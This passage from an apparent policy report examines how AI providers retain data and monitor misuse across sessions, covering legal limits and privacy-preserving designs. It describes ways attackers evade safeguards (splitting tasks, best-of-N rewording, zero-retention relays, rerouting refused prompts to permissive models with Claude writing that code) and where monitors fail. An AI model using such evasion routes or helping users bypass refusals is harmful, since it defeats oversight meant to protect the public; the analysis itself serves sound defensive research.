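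The provider could also keep the session vectors after erasing the transcripts. The inventory would then keep growing no matter how slowly the attacker worked. But an investigator would have no text to check it against, and users couldn't prove that the monitor had wrongly attributed a component to them.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep

The rules for ordinary users are in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Businesses and developers have separate rules, including those in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *API and data retention*, and Google's *Abuse monitoring*. The table gives the date of each version.

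| Service | As of | Ordinary conversations | Temporary or deleted chats | Flagged or reviewed content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Nov 2026 | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it |
| ChatGPT, business workspaces | Nov 2026 | Until a user or the workspace's own policy deletes them | Up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires it |
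| OpenAI API | Nov 2026 | Abuse logs for up to 30 days | Not applicable | Longer if the law or protection from harm requires it |
| Claude, personal accounts | July 2026 | Until the user deletes them; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Deleted chats: up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 |
| Claude, business plans | June 2026 | Until the customer deletes them | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 |
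| Claude API | June and Nov 2026 | No more than 30 days for most models; at least 30 for the strongest | Not applicable | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 |
| Gemini app | Aug 2026 | 18 months, unless the user changes it | Temporary chats: 72 hours | Chats read by reviewers: up to 3 years |
| Gemini API | Feb 2026 | 55 days | Not applicable | No separate period given |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Nov 2026 | No routine abuse log | Not applicable | Suspicious prompts: up to 90 days |

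Some of the longest retention periods don't help account-level monitoring, because the retained data is no longer linked to an account. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and Anthropic de-identifies the training copies it keeps for five years.

Anthropic keeps flagged content longer, which helps investigators, but the flag usually comes from a check on one conversation. If a user splits a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless, the provider deletes them on the ordinary schedule. It therefore keeps the most evidence about people whom a per-conversation monitor has already flagged.

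Contracts can also limit monitoring. By default, Google exempts customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement from prompt logging for most of its own models. Customers on its standard online terms do not get this exemption.

### Deletion, temporary chats and other companies' clouds

A deleted chat disappears from the user's history immediately, but OpenAI and Anthropic may take up to 30 days to erase it from their systems. An attacker who deletes each conversation when it ends may still leave several weeks of evidence. In ChatGPT, files that the user has saved separately also remain after the chat is deleted, and project files remain until someone deletes them or the project, or a workspace policy removes them.

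Temporary chats stay out of the user's history, but the provider can still monitor them. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps its copy for 72 hours, which would cover a project finished in one evening but not one resumed every weekend. According to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, a temporary chat can use existing memories but doesn't create or update any, so someone could use stored project notes without adding to them.

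Anthropic keeps session transcripts from the agents it hosts for developers until the customer deletes them, but its memory tool for developers stores memories on the customer's own systems.

Companies can also use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Anthropic says the data Amazon and Google retain for its strongest models stays in their environments, but Google says customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must agree to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Without this sharing, a person who used Claude through both clouds and directly through Anthropic would have three separate histories.

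### Zero data retention and the strongest models

Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing them. Approved business and API customers can get it, but it has never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, and the provider still has account and billing details, but it can't review earlier requests when new ones look unusual.

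Zero-data-retention agreements still allow some data to be kept. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and answers from customers with these agreements for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier identifies as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention by default for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these as versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The company keeps their prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. These include espionage and extortion campaigns, as well as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps slightly rewording a request, often hundreds of times, until a version gets through. By default,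 no employee can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers can open it in limited cases, such as after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each access.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the requirement had kept financial institutions, healthcare providers and legal firms from adopting the models. In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* to keep offering zero retention, and previewed Private Safety Processing. In this system, automated tools look for patterns across related interactions while the text stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert.

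OpenAI and Anthropic agree that detection requires history. OpenAI said it needs some context over time to detect risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The companies differed over who should hold the text, but Anthropic soon announced a system similar to OpenAI's in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, with storage in the customer's own cloud. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications.

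As of November 2026, OpenAI can exclude a model from a particular customer's zero-retention terms after written notice. It may then keep encrypted logs that nobody reads unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

Google has similar rules. It may log use of one of its own models, a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser cybersecurity restrictions, and keep the logs for up to 30 days. It logs use of the most advanced Anthropic and OpenAI models on its cloud and keeps those logs for the same period, unless the model's maker approves an exemption.

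Customer-held records work best when the customer is honest. If a thief steals a bank's API key, the bank's security team wants to know and can read the transcripts. But an alert sent to a customer who is running the harmful project warns the attacker. Storing each customer's records separately also makes it harder to compare requests across customers, unless the automated system can read each store or keep data derived from it.

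### The virology platform

The best-documented abuse of zero retention began with a request for help writing a grant application, which one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked in May 2026. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect its transmission and immune evasion. Anthropic says such research could help develop vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. The application suggested that civilians would do the research, but at a military institute. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, Anthropic was concerned enough to investigate.

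The investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The researchers worked in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through US infrastructure to get around that restriction and used a zero-retention service to hide the content.

However, its developers also used Claude for their own work, through resellers and fake accounts outside the zero-retention channel. In those sessions, they described the researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals. The developers had built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

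Anthropic banned the accounts it had connected to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relays, and shared its findings with government authorities and the affected AI labs. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the researchers were still reaching Claude through partners with zero retention.

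The developer then changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and added a test to check that prompts Claude would normally reject did not reach it. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developer presented as a remedy for excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit its written results. Anthropic inferred from this that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

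The case partly supports keeping records, because the evidence about the developers came from accounts outside the zero-retention channel. But the first clue was a blocked request, which a check on one conversation could catch without any history. Anthropic writes that this request "would have normally been routed through" the platform, so its actual route is unclear. Nobody outside the platform knows whether the hidden traffic included a project that looked harmful only when its requests were read together. Longer retention wouldn't have stopped the operator from opening new accounts.

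Anthropic is the only source for this case. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check what it says, and it uses the case to argue for data retention. It doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm. In a separate sweep of 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

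### The tests in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers information about identifiable people. That includes a chat tied to a user's account and, in most cases, a risk score or session vector tied to one. A hashed user ID is still covered if the company can connect it to a person.

Every use of such data needs a lawful basis. For abuse detection, companies usually rely on the basis called "legitimate interests". To use it, a company has to identify a real and lawful interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and show that users' rights don't outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained these steps in guidelines it published for consultation in October 2024. The GDPR's preamble lists fraud prevention as a legitimate interest.

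Google relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for detecting abuse in Gemini, but on consent for Gemini's memory feature. A user can therefore withdraw consent to memory without ending abuse monitoring.

Detection research bears on the necessity test. If a session judge caught as many attacks as Magnet, a provider could hardly justify keeping months of session vectors. In Isak and Dressman's test, the session judge caught far fewer, which supports keeping some data. But this result doesn't settle the balance between detection and privacy on a real service, where almost all the people monitored are innocent.

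Purpose limitation requires a company to state its purposes when it collects data and bars later uses incompatible with them. A company can list abuse detection in its privacy notice from the start. Problems are more likely when data moves between companies. According to OpenAI's *EU privacy policy*, the company receives information from security and safety partners to prevent fraud and abuse. If two labs pooled personal data to find an attacker who used both their models, each would need a lawful basis for sharing it.

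The GDPR's storage limitation rule lets a company keep identifiable data only as long as its purpose requires. The rule sets no number of days, so the company has to justify the period it chooses. Google retains data for abuse monitoring for 30, 55 or 90 days depending on the product, which suggests that no single period is obviously right. Users can object when a company relies on legitimate interests to process their data, but the company may continue if it can show compelling grounds that override the users' interests.

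Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing sensitive data, which includes data that reveals someone's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. The exceptions include explicit consent and laws that serve a substantial public interest, but not legitimate interests alone. People tell assistants about their illnesses and beliefs, and a monitoring system can't detect that a message is sensitive without processing it. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition applies to the whole set. It is unsettled how far this ruling applies to chatbot security logs. A label such as "suspected bomb-maker" might also fall under Article 10, which restricts the processing of data about criminal offences.

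Scoring a person's behaviour over months is also profiling. The GDPR permits profiling that meets its other requirements, but Article 22 generally bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

Blocking one answer is probably not significant enough to fall under the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, but closing an account that someone needs for work might be. Having a person routinely approve the software's recommendations doesn't avoid the rule, because regulators' guidelines call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company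 relies heavily on it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending several GDPR rules, including the one on automated decisions.

When a company builds a product on an AI provider's API, the provider usually acts as a processor, which handles personal data on the customer's instructions. If the provider searches that data for its own purposes, it generally takes on a controller's responsibilities and needs its own lawful basis.

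CX Today's claim that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is too broad, because the law allows storage that meets these tests. Some of the difficulty comes from contracts rather than the law. Businesses told Anthropic that when they add a company that stores their data, they have to notify all their own customers and update contracts.

### US law and the 2025 preservation order

The United States has no general federal privacy law, only laws for particular fields such as health care, though some states have broader ones. California's law lets companies refuse a deletion request if they need the data for security. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives people about its privacy practices, so a company can be held to the retention period it publishes. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, doesn't require immediate deletion, and Anthropic's service for customers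 covered by it relies instead on encryption, access controls and audit logs.

A court can require a company to keep data it had promised to delete. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output data that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, and it didn't affect zero-retention customers because OpenAI had no data of theirs to preserve.

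OpenAI fought the order and called it an overreach. Its obligation under the order ended on September 26, 2025, but a month later it still held some data from April to September of that year. Only a small legal and security team could access that data, and only to meet legal obligations. The order therefore weakened users' privacy without giving abuse monitors a longer history to examine.

### The case against long histories

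People ask assistants about illness, abuse, debt and legal trouble, and may stop asking if they think a company is keeping a file on them. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US surveillance, although reading them was legal. Chatbot users may react differently. They might fear a company less than an intelligence agency, but they also reveal far more in a conversation than by opening an article. Novelists and reporters who cover extremism have the most to fear from monitoring that combines months of their questions.

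Keeping records longer also prolongs the effects of mistakes. If Anthropic's software wrongly flags a chat, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the safety score for up to seven. The score could then count against the user for up to five years after the text that would disprove it is deleted.

Stored conversations can leak. If use is steady, a service that keeps chats for 18 months has about 18 times as many that could leak as one that keeps them for 30 days. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that a DeepSeek database containing chat histories was open to the internet.

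Governments can demand whatever a company has stored, and Google lists enforceable government requests among its reasons for processing Gemini data. A monitor that ranks users by suspicion would make such demands more powerful, because an agency could ask for everyone above a score instead of naming a suspect. Legal safeguards may also fail. Anthropic describes a user, probably a consultant to Mali's intelligence service, who had Claude help build a national surveillance platform and asked it to remove the warrant requirement from the part that writes dossiers on phone users.

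Some professionals can't let a provider's staff read their work, however careful the staff are. Anthropic's customers mentioned privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports, and many said any human reviewer had to be one of their own employees.

### The case for keeping them

The safety argument for monitoring across sessions is strongest where checks on single sessions have already failed. Anthropic investigated an Iranian group that used free accounts to build malware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the group split the work into smaller sessions.

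In another case, an app studio in China ran more than 4,700 Claude personas on dating apps it advertised as fully human. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Their instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money.

Keeping records can also protect the customers who object to it. If someone steals a business's API key, the business needs a history of its normal use to notice unusual activity.

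Detecting these threats requires different amounts of history. Someone who sends hundreds of variations of a jailbreak may finish within an hour, so a log that lasts a day or two would often be enough. The intrusion campaign that ran on stolen keys lasted a month, and a patient attacker can wait out any fixed retention period. A provider could keep full text briefly and a much smaller record for longer, which would reduce the damage from a breach but not the risk that a false suspicion persists. Anthropic's published reasons for choosing 30 days don't include an estimate of how many more attacks it catches than it would with seven, although the necessity test depends on that kind of comparison.

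## Monitoring that exposes less of what users write

Retention limits control how long a provider keeps people's text. Several research teams have worked on the separate problem of how much of that text anyone needs to see.

| Approach | What the provider still learns | Accumulation it could catch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of groups of conversations | Topics and group sizes, plus account details in safety investigations | Many accounts doing similar things | In use at Anthropic |
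| Statistics with added noise | Approximate totals | Large shifts in use, but not one user's project | In use for a Google phone app; research for chatbots |
| Derived records | A score or list of components for each account | Slow projects in one account | Safety scores in use; component lists are research |
| Anonymous tokens | That an eligible person sent a request | None, though they cap volume | In use on websites; a proposal for misuse monitoring |
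| One pseudonym per person | One person's history, without a name | Projects that one person spreads over several accounts | A proposal for misuse monitoring |
| Secure hardware | Whatever the approved program releases | Depends on the program | In use for analytics; a proposal for cross-session monitoring |
| Controlled human review | The full text of selected conversations | Whatever an earlier check has flagged | In use at Anthropic |

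### How Clio summarizes conversations

Clio is Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude. It gives analysts descriptions of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. Clio extracts features from each conversation. A model summarizes the topic, for example, while ordinary software counts the turns.
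2. Clio converts the topic summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones.
3. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description.
4. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow tasks.
5. Analysts explore the groups on a map, where they can also compare features such as language.

Clio instructs both models to leave out private information, discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and uses an auditing model to remove any description that might identify a person or a small organization. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw text, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. These figures depend on the auditor's own judgment, though it judged 98% of the examples correctly in a separate test.

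To measure accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics. Clio placed 94% under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set covering 18 harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. The team attributes the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material. Neither test measures how much coordinated abuse Clio finds.

### Clio as an abuse detector

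When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results back to accounts. The privacy results above therefore don't apply to these runs.

In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Clio also found a network that used the same complex prompt structure for sexual role-play, and several accounts that resold access to Claude.

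All three cases involved large amounts of similar traffic. Because Clio groups conversations by topic, it would probably put the parts of a divided task in different groups. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, and that it may miss harm spread subtly over requests to different models. They treat its groups as leads and don't impose automatic penalties based on them alone.

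Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, after a pilot in which three outside research groups studied about 250,000 conversations each. If a research run reveals violations, the company's safeguards team receives the aggregated data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the tool's descriptions tend to overstate harm, partly because the instructions favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. The tool also sorts each conversation into only one group, although roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

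### An attack on the summaries

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could extract one person's secret from Clio's published descriptions. They ran a local copy of Clio on 1,000 public chats plus artificial medical conversations. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and one symptom, and planted chats designed to join the target's group and influence its description.

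When Claude models ran the copy, the attacker identified the target's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% when guessing from the known facts alone. A more cautious version of the attack gave an answer in only 17% of cases, but every answer was correct. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, it still worked on 2% of targets. Clio's auditor did no better than the other protections. It passed all 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease and gave more than half of them its top privacy rating.

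Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. An attacker would have to plant chats without knowing the study's questions or dates, and the chats would have to be selected in random sampling and pass human review. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's published data and failed, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't test planted chats, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know enough about a study to target it.

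The dispute is mainly about published data, since the results of safety runs stay with authorized staff. But the attack also shows that text in a conversation can change the description of its group, so investigators can't assume that a group with a harmless label contains only harmless conversations.

Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially for future studies. This would protect users better but hide more small groups, including any ten accounts that share a harmful project.

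### Differential privacy and the lone attacker

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead of relying on a model to remove private details. A system adds random noise to its results so that they would look almost the same with or without any one record. For any set of possible results *S*, the guarantee is

Pr(result in *S*, with the record) ≤ *e*^ε × Pr(result in *S*, without it) + δ

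The same limit holds with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is a version of Clio with this guarantee. It adds noise when it chooses the centres of its groups and when it measures their sizes, and it skips groups that appear too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a second model writes each group's description from the most common keywords without seeing any conversation.

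Urania's privacy guarantee removes a lot of detail. Compared with a simplified copy of Clio, Urania covered 72% of topics at its weakest privacy setting and 8% at its strongest, while the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting had a total ε of about 5, which lets one conversation make a result up to 148 times as likely. The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each user, so someone with hundreds of conversations gets much weaker protection. Urania still resisted the planted-chat attack better than Clio. At a very loose ε of 25, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were right on Claude models, compared with 100% against Clio.

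Later designs recover some of the detail. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions analysts want to answer. Its system sorts conversations into detailed categories and releases an artificial table with similar statistics. It answered factual questions about a public chat dataset 12.7 percentage points more accurately than the best earlier private method. Noise can hide rare categories, so a model proposes extra ones from general knowledge. Questions about long sequences of changing topics remain difficult. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes a method that limits how much each record can add to a public list of concepts and releases noisy totals.

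Better engineering can't make these systems good at finding one attacker, because the privacy guarantee is designed to prevent that. Suppose a system protects all of a user's data with an ε of 1, and a provider sets an alarm that goes off 1% of the time when no attacker is present. Adding one attacker can raise that rate to at most about 2.7%, however dangerous the project is. The limit rises to about 55% with four accounts and exceeds 100% with five, so it no longer restricts the alarm rate. A differentially private monitor could therefore detect a large campaign, but the provider would need a separate, less private process to identify the accounts.

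### Keeping a record instead of the text

A provider could also delete conversations and keep only a monitor's findings, such as Magnet's inventory of components. If experts list 200 components, storing one bit for each takes 25 bytes, less space than a short sentence.

Such a record is still personal data when it is tied to an account. Anthropic's appendix cites three tests for anonymous data from draft European guidelines: nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or infer something specific about that person. The record fails all three when it is stored under a user ID, because it describes one account, connects to billing details, and exists so that the provider can draw conclusions about the account's owner.

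A short record can also be more sensitive than the text behind it. Isak and Dressman suggest that a similar design could detect a delusion or crisis that develops over weeks. This might help someone get support early, but the provider would hold a compact file on that person's mental health.

Embeddings, which the clustering monitor stores, aren't a safe substitute for text either. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings.

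Derived records are hard to audit because they leave out the evidence. If an inventory lists a password form, a reviewer can't tell whether the assistant wrote a copy of a bank's login page or a form for a school website. If the provider keeps only the combined inventory, errors are also harder to correct, because it doesn't show which session a component came from or whether it came from more than one. A reviewer can learn even less from a risk score of 0.83, and the provider may have retired the classifier that produced it.

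These gaps also make appeals difficult. One possible solution is for the user to keep the transcript while the provider keeps a cryptographic hash of it, a short code computed from the text that would be different if anyone altered the text. On appeal, the user could submit the transcript and the provider could check it against the hash. This is only a proposal, and it wouldn't help people who had deleted their copy.

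### Anonymous tokens and proof of personhood

Anonymous credentials let people prove that they may use a service without saying who they are. The basic technique, the blind signature, dates from work by the cryptographer David Chaum in 1982. Suppose Maya pays for an assistant that allows 20 conversations a day:

1. Her phone creates 20 random numbers and disguises them mathematically.
2. The provider checks her subscription and signs the disguised numbers.
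3. Her phone removes the disguise, which leaves valid signatures on numbers the provider has never seen.
4. She spends one signed number per conversation, and the provider rejects any number that someone has already used.

The provider learns that a subscriber started each conversation, but the tokens don't show which subscriber. Websites already use a related system, Privacy Pass, to let visitors skip tests that tell people from bots.

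These tokens make accumulation harder to detect. The provider can't connect Maya's Monday conversation with her Thursday one, and it can't connect an attacker's conversations either. The daily limit would slow a campaign that needs thousands of answers, but someone who needs a dozen could collect them in a day.

Proof-of-personhood schemes aim to give each person only one credential. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" that would give each person one lasting pseudonym per service, with a different pseudonym for each service. An issuer might check a government document or a biometric before issuing a credential. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises for a similar purpose.

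A lasting pseudonym would give a monitor one history per person. Suppose an attack requires five components and a monitor flags anyone who has four. If an attacker used a different account for each component, but all five accounts had to share one pseudonym, the monitor would flag the attacker at the fourth component. But if the attacker recruited two friends, the three histories might contain two, two and one components, and the monitor would flag none of them. The credential limits how many identities a person holds, but it doesn't show who shares answers.

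Sun and colleagues note that requiring strong identity evidence reduces access and privacy. If each person can have only one pseudonym, a user the provider bans by mistake can't start again under a new one. Hiding users' names also limits what the provider can do in an emergency. If a pseudonymous user described plans for a shooting, the provider could close the account but might be unable to tell the police whom to look for.

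### Secure hardware and human reviewers

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that hides data from the machine's owner while a program processes it. The hardware can also prove to outsiders which program is running. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google uses this technology in Recorder, an app for its Pixel phones.

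If a user has agreed to share data, the phone encrypts some transcripts and specifies which processing steps may decrypt them. A key service releases the keys only to those steps, and both the service and the steps run in secure hardware. A small model then sorts the transcripts by topic, and Google receives only the totals, with noise added for differential privacy. Google has published the code so that outsiders can check it, though Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current secure hardware has known weaknesses.

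Recorder's system analyses how people use a product and doesn't look for abuse. Even if a developer wrote a question to single out one user, the noisy totals wouldn't reveal the answer. A misuse monitor would need a different output, because someone has to learn which account to investigate. A provider could run a monitor like Magnet inside secure hardware, store each user's inventory there encrypted, and release only an account ID and the type of suspected attack. This could catch slow accumulation in one account, or across accounts if the monitor had evidence linking them. OpenAI has previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to produce a similarly limited alert.

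Publishing the monitor's code would let users check what it does, but attackers could study it too. A provider might publish only the part that limits what information leaves the hardware and keep the detection rules secret. Users could then verify how much the monitor reveals, but not whether it flags them fairly.

Private processing can also remove evidence that other monitoring relies on. Google's Private AI Compute runs some Pixel features in secure hardware on Google's servers, and outside companies relay the traffic so that Google can't connect an IP address to a query (InfoQ, 2025). That protects users from tracking, but it removes one of the signals that can link an attacker's accounts.

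Most of these designs still need a person to read something before the provider punishes anyone. Clio's safety process limits that reading by having authorized staff look at the group descriptions first and open conversations only when a group seems suspicious. A stricter version, again only a proposal, would encrypt every transcript and have a key service like Google's unlock a transcript only after an alert, with a public count of how many it had unlocked. The more false alarms the detector raised, the less privacy this would preserve.

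## What providers disclose about account-level detection

Research papers report error rates for the monitors they test, but outsiders rely on companies' voluntary or legally required disclosures to learn about the monitors that run on real assistants. Most of these disclosures are case reports and ban totals, which don't show how much misuse the companies miss.

### Six providers compared

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the most. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, user reports and human review among the company's methods, and says that past or repeat violations affect the penalty. It doesn't explain how far back OpenAI looks or whether a violation on one account counts against another. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives totals for bans and appeals.

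In the table, "not found" means that a search found no disclosure covering the company's AI assistant or API. The company may still have a detection system, or have described one somewhere less visible.

| Provider | Says it links sessions or accounts? | Signals it names | Accounts banned | Appeals | Police referrals | Sharing with other companies | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
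| OpenAI | Yes, it bans clusters of accounts | Prompt language, working hours, VPN use, matching social media posts | No overall total found | Offers appeals; no overall total found | Criteria published; number not found | Yes | Not found for account linking |
| Anthropic | Yes, across accounts and products | Payment methods, request metadata, shared infrastructure, repeated habits | 11.4 million in January–June 2026 | 398,000, of which 42,000 succeeded | Shares some cases with authorities; number not found | Yes, including rival labs | Not found for account linking |
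| Google | Describes attackers who pool accounts; own linking method not found | Recommends network data tied to account-pooling services | Not found | Not found | Not found | Industry agreement | Not found |
| Microsoft | Yes, it scores patterns in each customer's use | Frequency and severity of flagged content, repeated jailbreak attempts | Not found | Not found | Not found | Industry agreement | Not found |
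| Meta | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Industry agreement | Not found |
| xAI | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

Microsoft's entry comes from its documentation for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. Meta has published many reports on networks of fake accounts, but they concern Facebook and Instagram rather than its AI assistant. The industry agreement dates from March 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about threats. Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were members at the time.

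Police referrals are easy to confuse with two figures that companies do publish, one of which is the number of requests they receive from governments. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, governments made 620 requests for account details such as names and payment records in the first half of 2026, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. For the previous six months, OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* reported 224, 75 and 10 respectively. In all these cases the authorities approached OpenAI, so the rise doesn't show that OpenAI reported more users to them.

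OpenAI and Anthropic also disclose how many reports of child sexual abuse material they make to a national clearinghouse. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 and Anthropic made 15,079. About 84% of Anthropic's reports came from comparing files with a database of known images, a check that needs only one file and no account history. No similar count was found for users reported over planned violence, although OpenAI loosened its criteria for those referrals after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

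### How investigators find an operation

Providers disclose more about their detection methods in case reports. In its September 2026 publication, Anthropic describes how it found each of nine influence operations. Two cases began with outside tips and two with "internal detections". Anthropic attributes the other five to its own investigations but doesn't say what prompted them, so it is unclear how many operations an automated system would have found by itself.

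**Outside tips.** Researchers at INPACT's All Eyes on Wagner project alerted Anthropic to the Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic and helped confirm who was involved. OpenAI supplied the other tip, about an operator in Kenya who had returned to its platform after an earlier ban, and Anthropic then found the same kind of activity on Claude. Neither company's records would have shown the whole operation, so connecting the activity across the two platforms required communication between investigators.

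**Classifier flags.** A single blocked request can start an investigation of a whole account, as it did with the virology platform. Flagged content also helped Anthropic link a user to Chinese military research institutions. The user was building software for suppressing air defences. But an account may have no flags only because the classifiers missed something. In one of three linked surveillance cases in China, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

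**Behavioural signatures.** Once Anthropic understands an operation, it builds detections for the operator's habits. It did this after banning the Bangladeshi fake-news operation because it expected the operators to open new accounts. The operation's program requested content in fixed batches, a pattern that a new account would repeat unless someone changed the code. A signature like this helps catch a returning operator, but it can't find a new operator.

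OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes subtler habits. Users of a small group of accounts wrote emails for a supposed Hong Kong consultancy, but they prompted ChatGPT in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland, worked mainland office hours and connected through VPNs. Millions of honest people do each of these things. Here the habits were informative because they contradicted the group's cover story, and an investigator would have had to read that story to notice the contradiction.

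Anthropic connected about 70 fake news websites to one Claude account because the sites all used the same hosting set-up. The sites had also published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. In another case, shared infrastructure led Anthropic from one group of accounts to a second.

OpenAI also looks for links on other platforms. In its case study of Russian-speaking criminals, investigators connected several ChatGPT accounts to one operator, and the group posted evidence of its activities in a Telegram channel. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that X accounts from two suspected campaigns quoted the same message within a few hours. Some images had also appeared in an earlier operation, but investigators considered this too little to prove a connection.

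OpenAI often describes the accounts it finds as a "cluster". It used the word again for a pro-Russia operation in August 2026, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) covers in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. The June report on Chinese operations doesn't give the number of accounts in either of its two clusters. Readers can't judge how likely a cluster is to include an unrelated user without knowing its size and how strongly its accounts are linked.

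Even when a provider links accounts correctly, some of them may have been used only for harmless work. Anthropic found nine accounts belonging to a Russian team that was developing a drone swarm, and the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

**Retrospective sweeps.** Investigators can also choose a group of users and search their past activity. Anthropic did this in a 30-day sweep of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Some of these could have served both peaceful and harmful ends, and Claude's help with those ranged from organizing documents to speeding up the research itself.

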